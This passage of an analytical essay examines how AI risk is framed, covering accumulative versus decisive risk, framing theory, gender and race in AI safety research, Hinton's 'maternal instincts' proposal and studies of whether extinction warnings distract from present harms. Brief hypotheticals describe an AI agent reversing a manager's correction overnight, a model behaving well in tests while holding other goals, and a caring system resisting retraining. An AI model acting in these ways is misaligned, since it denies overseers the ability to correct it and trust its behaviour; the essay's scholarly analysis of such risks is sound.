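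Accumulative risk, if it is real, calls for different remedies than decisive risk. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends centralized controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for a crisis that could spread from bank to bank. Researchers who had considered only decisive risk might build the centralized system and never ask for the distributed one, as the agenda claim predicts. The idea of accumulative risk also narrows the disagreement between Kate Crawford and the people she criticized in 2016, because some of the present harms she thought they were neglecting could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh doesn't say that every social harm is one.

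It is less clear that gender explains the neglect. Kasirzadeh suggests two other reasons: earlier work concentrated on AI systems that act as agents, and its best-known authors often belonged to movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which many people who study present harms reject. She also says other scholars had already moved beyond the decisive view, and those she lists include two men, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika.

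Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may drive away researchers with other concerns. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found many on ordinary problems, the largest group being on noisy data and unusual inputs. Other approaches to safety exist, so if the people who worry about extinction overlook them, the problem is inattention rather than a lack of ideas. The review can't show whether anyone has been driven away, and it leaves out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

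### When a new hypothesis adds to the danger

A reason to expect an accumulative catastrophe need not be a reason to doubt a decisive one. The doctor's case was different because the doctor was looking for the one disease that explained a fever, so adding malaria to the list made flu less likely. Suppose someone gives a decisive catastrophe a 5% chance and then becomes convinced that an accumulative one has a 3% chance. If only one of them can happen, the total risk rises to 8%, which is no reason to be less afraid. But the decisive kind now makes up about five-eighths of the danger instead of all of it, which is a reason to spread the spending on remedies more widely.

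Other additions would lower the total. Joe Carlsmith suggests that AIs with alien motives might still follow instructions safely, an outcome that people can overlook if they think only of obedient machines and murderous ones. So a critic who says that a narrow group has missed something still has to say what it missed. Adding a possibility that fits the evidence poorly changes little. If only 2% of malaria patients had a low platelet count, thinking of malaria would have lowered the probability of flu from 67% to about 63%.

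Critics also can't add every proposed idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how people who want more viewpoints in science could keep creationism out. Okruhlik's first step suggests that a rival hypothesis has to be developed enough to test. A bad motive is not enough to exclude a hypothesis. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who took a fee from the tobacco industry, proposed that the early stages of lung cancer make people smoke. His hypothesis was testable, whatever his reasons for proposing it.

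The four-step argument for AI existential risk is a chain of premises leading to a catastrophe, not a comparison of rival explanations. But Okruhlik's argument can still matter to a premise that rests on such a comparison. For example, a model might behave well in tests because it has the goals its developers wanted, or because it has other goals and has learned that good behaviour is rewarded. Researchers who considered only these two explanations would miss a third, that the model has no stable goals and behaves well only in situations that resemble its training. They could test for this by giving the model unfamiliar tasks and checking whether its failures serve any consistent aim.

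## What does framing analysis show about risks and remedies?

Two people can consider the same possible futures, without omitting any of the rival hypotheses that Okruhlik worried would be missing, and still disagree about what needs fixing. Communication scholars study this kind of disagreement as framing, which means selecting some aspects of an issue to promote a particular account of the problem, its causes and its remedies. Their method suits the agenda claim because people who propose remedies leave texts that anyone can read.

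### One story, two frames

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in 1993. He wrote that a frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgment and propose a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists who used it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

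Wording alone can have a large effect on which remedy people prefer. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% preferred it.

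Different frames for AI usually include different facts as well as different wording. Suppose a delivery company puts an AI agent in charge of its drivers' shifts and tells it to reduce late deliveries. The agent cuts the hours of the slowest drivers, most of whom are migrants working in districts with bad roads. A manager restores the old rota, and the agent reverses the manager's change overnight.

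| Entman's function | Loss of control | Harm to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The agent undid a manager's correction | Drivers lost pay and nobody told them why |
| Cause | Training that rewards results, and more access than the job needed | A target that ignores the state of the roads, and drivers with no say in it |
| Judgment | The company was reckless to use a system it couldn't correct | The company treated migrant drivers unfairly |
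| Remedy | Shutdown tests, limits on access, licences for powerful agents | Back pay, a right of appeal, audits by ethnicity, a union vote on targets |

Both columns are accurate, but their remedies address different harms. With a perfect off-switch, the manager could stop the agent but still keep its unfair rota. Back pay and appeals would help the drivers but wouldn't prevent the agent from overruling the manager. A few remedies, such as a log of every change the agent makes, would help with both. Deciding which to pay for first depends on how likely and how bad each kind of harm is, which the table doesn't show.

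Real campaigns divide in much the same way. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from three camps. People who fear extinction ask for technical alignment research and global containment. Critical scholars put surveillance, the exploitation of labour and racial bias first. Accelerationists think regulation is the danger because it would hold back innovation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to both extreme hope and extreme fear in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They ask for accountability and say they also take long-term risks seriously.

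### Working back from the remedy

The political scientist Carol Bacchi starts instead with the remedy a policy proposes. She asks what the problem is "represented to be", and then looks for what the policy leaves unquestioned. For example, if a government offers women training to raise their pay, it implies that women earn less because they lack training, and it leaves the role of employers unquestioned.

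In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) searched the main international documents on AI governance for explicit references to gender. The OECD's recommendation on AI contains one. The G20 copied it into its own principles, and its statement also supports training girls in digital skills. The two main documents of the G7's Hiroshima process contain none, while UNESCO's recommendation devotes a policy area to gender.

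By Bacchi's method, that training implies that girls lack skills, which may be true of some. But Cupać also describes a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018, which had learned from the records of mostly male applicants and marked down CVs that referred to women's organisations. A graduate of the training who listed a women's coding club on her CV could have scored worse for it, and helping her would have required someone to test the tool.

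Cupać measures gender directly, as a topic in documents. But a count of mentions can't show how well a document protects women because, as Cupać acknowledges, a general ban on discrimination covers women without naming them.

Bacchi's question can also be asked about legislation on catastrophic risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite California's bill SB 1047 as a sign that extinction narratives have begun to shape policy. The bill would have required safety tests for AI models, set up an oversight board and made large companies legally liable. These remedies imply that the problem is partly dangerous models and partly companies that can release them without paying for the damage. But the bill was written on the assumption that companies would go on building such models. That assumption is open to Kielos-Marçal's complaint that people learn to see technology as something to adapt to.

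The liability rule shows that fear of extinction can lead to proposals that companies have reason to dislike. Swoboda and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that it could burden the state's AI companies. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, expressed a common suspicion about the extinction frame. It argued that the spectre of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. SB 1047 fits badly with that claim, though one bill can't refute a claim about a general pattern.

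### Five newspaper articles

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, studied how British newspapers presented AI as an existential risk. Horváthová used critical discourse analysis, which examines the wording of a text, then how people produce and use it, then the social structures around it. She found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and chose five for close reading. They came from the *Daily Mail*, the *Independent*, the *Guardian*, the *Times* and Scotland's *Herald*.

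The articles said little about how AI might cause extinction. They typically quoted an influential person on the danger, then turned to other subjects, such as competition with China or Scottish industry. The coverage therefore gave readers little evidence of the danger beyond the speakers' word. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton came up often, and only the *Guardian* piece seriously questioned the motives of people who warn of extinction.

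Horváthová's evidence about gender is much weaker. She observes that the five articles cite only men from the global north, and that one of the few women they mention appears as the victim of a misused picture. She did not count sources across the other 191 articles. She picked the five to cover different themes, so they are weak evidence about the rest. Even if she had picked them at random, there would be about a one in twenty chance of all five citing only men if just 55% of all the articles did.

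She also lacks a comparison with articles about AI that don't mention extinction. Women hold under 14% of executive positions in AI worldwide, according to figures Cupać cites. A journalist who quoted five executives at random would quote five men at least 47% of the time, whatever the article was about. The five pieces also include the *Guardian* one, in which the novelist Stephen Marche dismisses the apocalypse, so men supplied reassurance as well as alarm.

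The "male" in the dissertation's title is an inference from a few texts, and an error in the background chapters shows how such inferences can go wrong. Horváthová wrongly names Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its founders were Max Tegmark and four others, including two women, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna.

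### How experts come to share a frame

Journalists get many of their frames from experts. Hendrik Schopmans studied the experts in *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat* (2022). The subtitle refers to the "epistemic politics" of AI governance, the struggle over whose knowledge defines the problem. The paper is about expertise, and it would bear on gender only if someone added data about who the experts are.

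Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023) describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share convictions about what matters and what counts as knowledge. They draw their material from four areas in which the community forms and sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

The practices that Ahmed and colleagues describe could narrow an agenda. Suppose a student reads a forum, follows its career advice, wins a prize for an essay on catastrophic risk and gets a job at a safety organisation. At every stage, the people who judge her work agree about which problems are important. This example supports the agenda claim without the origin claim, because nobody in it needs to fear being outshone by a machine. But the agenda would narrow in the same way if half the community were women, and Ahmed and colleagues don't measure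 the effect of gender. To find out whether gender matters, someone could ask women and men within the community to rank the same list of remedies.

Academic papers on existential risk seem to have a narrow focus too. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles and found many that compared AI with human minds, but few that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their search terms, which included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable" AI, may partly explain this, because papers that use such phrases are more likely to discuss AI escaping human control than the companies that own it. The review doesn't measure gender either.

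### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

The largest of these studies, *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), examines race. It starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity as a whole. Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from this argument and stated in advance what would count against each. They then had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025.

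| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva and Oduro told the models to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem, which kept most research on race out of the safety category. They acknowledge this and offer other measures that avoid the problem. The best is vocabulary, which the models coded separately. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the language of safety.

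Some of the other 251 show why the label matters. They examine how toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. Developers install these filters to make systems safer, but the researchers published their findings as ethics. A safety team that tests its filter only against people trying to get around it will miss this harm and have no reason to look for a remedy.

Silva and Oduro conclude that whether the field classifies a harm as catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts can't establish this, because the study didn't measure severity. Researchers who cared only about how many people die, and not who they are, might also write about extinction and leave out discrimination. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare how the field classifies equally severe harms to different groups.

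They also report that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, are about the catastrophic risks that the field uses to explain its importance. That figure is probably too low, since it covers topics such as biological weapons and deceptive models but leaves out research on interpreting and training models, much of which people do because they worry about losing control of AI.

The study codes the race of people mentioned in abstracts. It doesn't record the researchers' race or sex. It also doesn't code gender as a topic, though the same method could.

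### Hinton's mothers

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before, based a proposed remedy for AI risk on a gendered image. He said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". According to CNN, he thought companies would fail if they tried to keep people dominant and AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways around the controls. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts.

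In Entman's terms, Hinton changed the problem from a machine that escapes to one that doesn't care about people, and the remedy from restraining the machine to shaping its motives. Engineers who agreed with him would spend less time on restraints and more on motives.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, said Hinton's framing was wrong and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun wrote that Hinton had given a simplified version of LeCun's own proposal, in which AI systems can pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans. LeCun compared these guardrails to instincts, and so used the idea of instinct to recommend the submission that Hinton had just rejected.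 The idea therefore leaves much of the design open.

Without the maternal metaphor, the proposal is that a system should have human welfare as a final goal and keep that goal as it becomes more capable. It might keep the goal without further intervention, because a system that cared about people would have the same reason to resist retraining as the theorem-proving machine. Hinton made this point when he said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their instinct. But giving the system the right goal is an old difficulty, and the comparison with mothers doesn't help with it. Evolution favoured maternal care over millions of years because children carry their parents' genes, and developers can't copy that process.

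The image does add an example of a capable agent serving a helpless one, which is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence always leads to domination. It also adds some assumptions that an engineer should examine. Mothers overrule babies about food and bedtime, which is close to what worried Li. Mothers also usually care most about their own children, and an AI that protected its owner's family that fiercely could be dangerous to everyone else.

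Nothing in the engineering depends on the parent being female. A version of Dowling's swapped-author test shows this, since "fatherly instincts" or "a good nurse's concern" would describe the same goal. The word "maternal" mainly conveys that caring comes naturally to women, and Sandra Harding's observation about men who don't notice that washing shirts is work suggests why some women might object. Hinton, an eminent man frightened of AI, thought of a mother when he looked for an answer, which also counts against any simple link between men and masculine images of AI.

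### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the extinction frame often say that it distracts from harms AI already causes, and they have some reason to. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro). But it would take empirical evidence to show whether such remarks reduce concern about surveillance.

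Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not vary between topics. Participants then rated various effects of AI.

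The headlines about extinction did make people take it more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They changed as follows, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
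|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The distraction claim predicts a fall, and only the second study found one. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests about three would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significance, and among the results in the table only the first study's rise remained clearly significant. The third study had more participants and found no fall. Its margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as 0.42 is hard to reconcile with its result.

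This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias and job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

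Her caution is justified. The participants saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers see such stories for years. They also rated each worry separately, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower. In the third study, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, even though an existential catastrophe would kill everybody. Perhaps they didn't picture extinction, or perhaps they had rated the immediate risks so close to the maximum of ten that they couldn't rate extinction much higher.

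### Money and laws

Budgets and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry is not. AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from a 2023 book by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, makes the distraction claim about valuable resources and legislators' attention. By then, according to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't measure what happened there.

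Shares of funding can be a misleading measure of crowding out. Suppose a foundation spends its whole budget of $10 million a year on present harms. If a new donor gives it another $5 million for research on extinction, the share for present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the amount stays at $10 million. If the foundation instead moves $3 million of its original budget to extinction research, the share falls only to 70%, but work on present harms loses $3 million. To find crowding out, a researcher would have to know what funders would otherwise have done with the money.

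Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed distraction is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They find little sign of distraction in legislation. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. A year later Newsom also signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and that is a reason to check the examples. They are accurate, but there are only a handful, and they can't show whether work on SB 1047 kept staff from drafting other bills.

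Silva and Oduro's counts, which they collected for another purpose, show that ethics papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0% of everything the ten conferences accepted while safety papers multiplied. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Safety research therefore didn't drive out ethics research, but it may have slowed that field's growth, for example by attracting students who would otherwise have studied discrimination.

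### When does framing analysis turn into psychology?

Framing analysis can show which remedies people have overlooked, but not how likely a danger is. A frame can leave out a great deal and still describe a real danger. American reporters who blamed civil wars on communist rebels often missed the local causes, but the Soviet Union did have thousands of nuclear warheads. Similarly, safety researchers may ignore race and still be right about the risk of extinction.

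Analysts who forget this tend to attribute the frame to the fears of the people who use it. Horváthová does so near the end of her discussion. After noting that the five articles cite only men, she writes that the debate is "fully captured by the Frankenstein Complex", Isaac Asimov's name for the anxiety that machines will surpass their makers. This is the origin claim again, and her material can't support it. By her own account, the articles barely described how AI might cause extinction, so they can't show whether the people they quoted were influenced by an old myth or had worked through an argument that the journalists left out.

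Silva and Oduro's discussion of company safety policies avoids this mistake. Leading AI developers publish documents listing the dangers that would make them stop or add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these documents mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most set no threshold for discrimination, however widespread. They name two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere. Anyone can check this finding by reading the policies, and it doesn't depend on whether fear or greed motivated the people who wrote them. To remedy the gap, a company could add a threshold for discrimination, as Nvidia did, without first deciding how likely extinction is.
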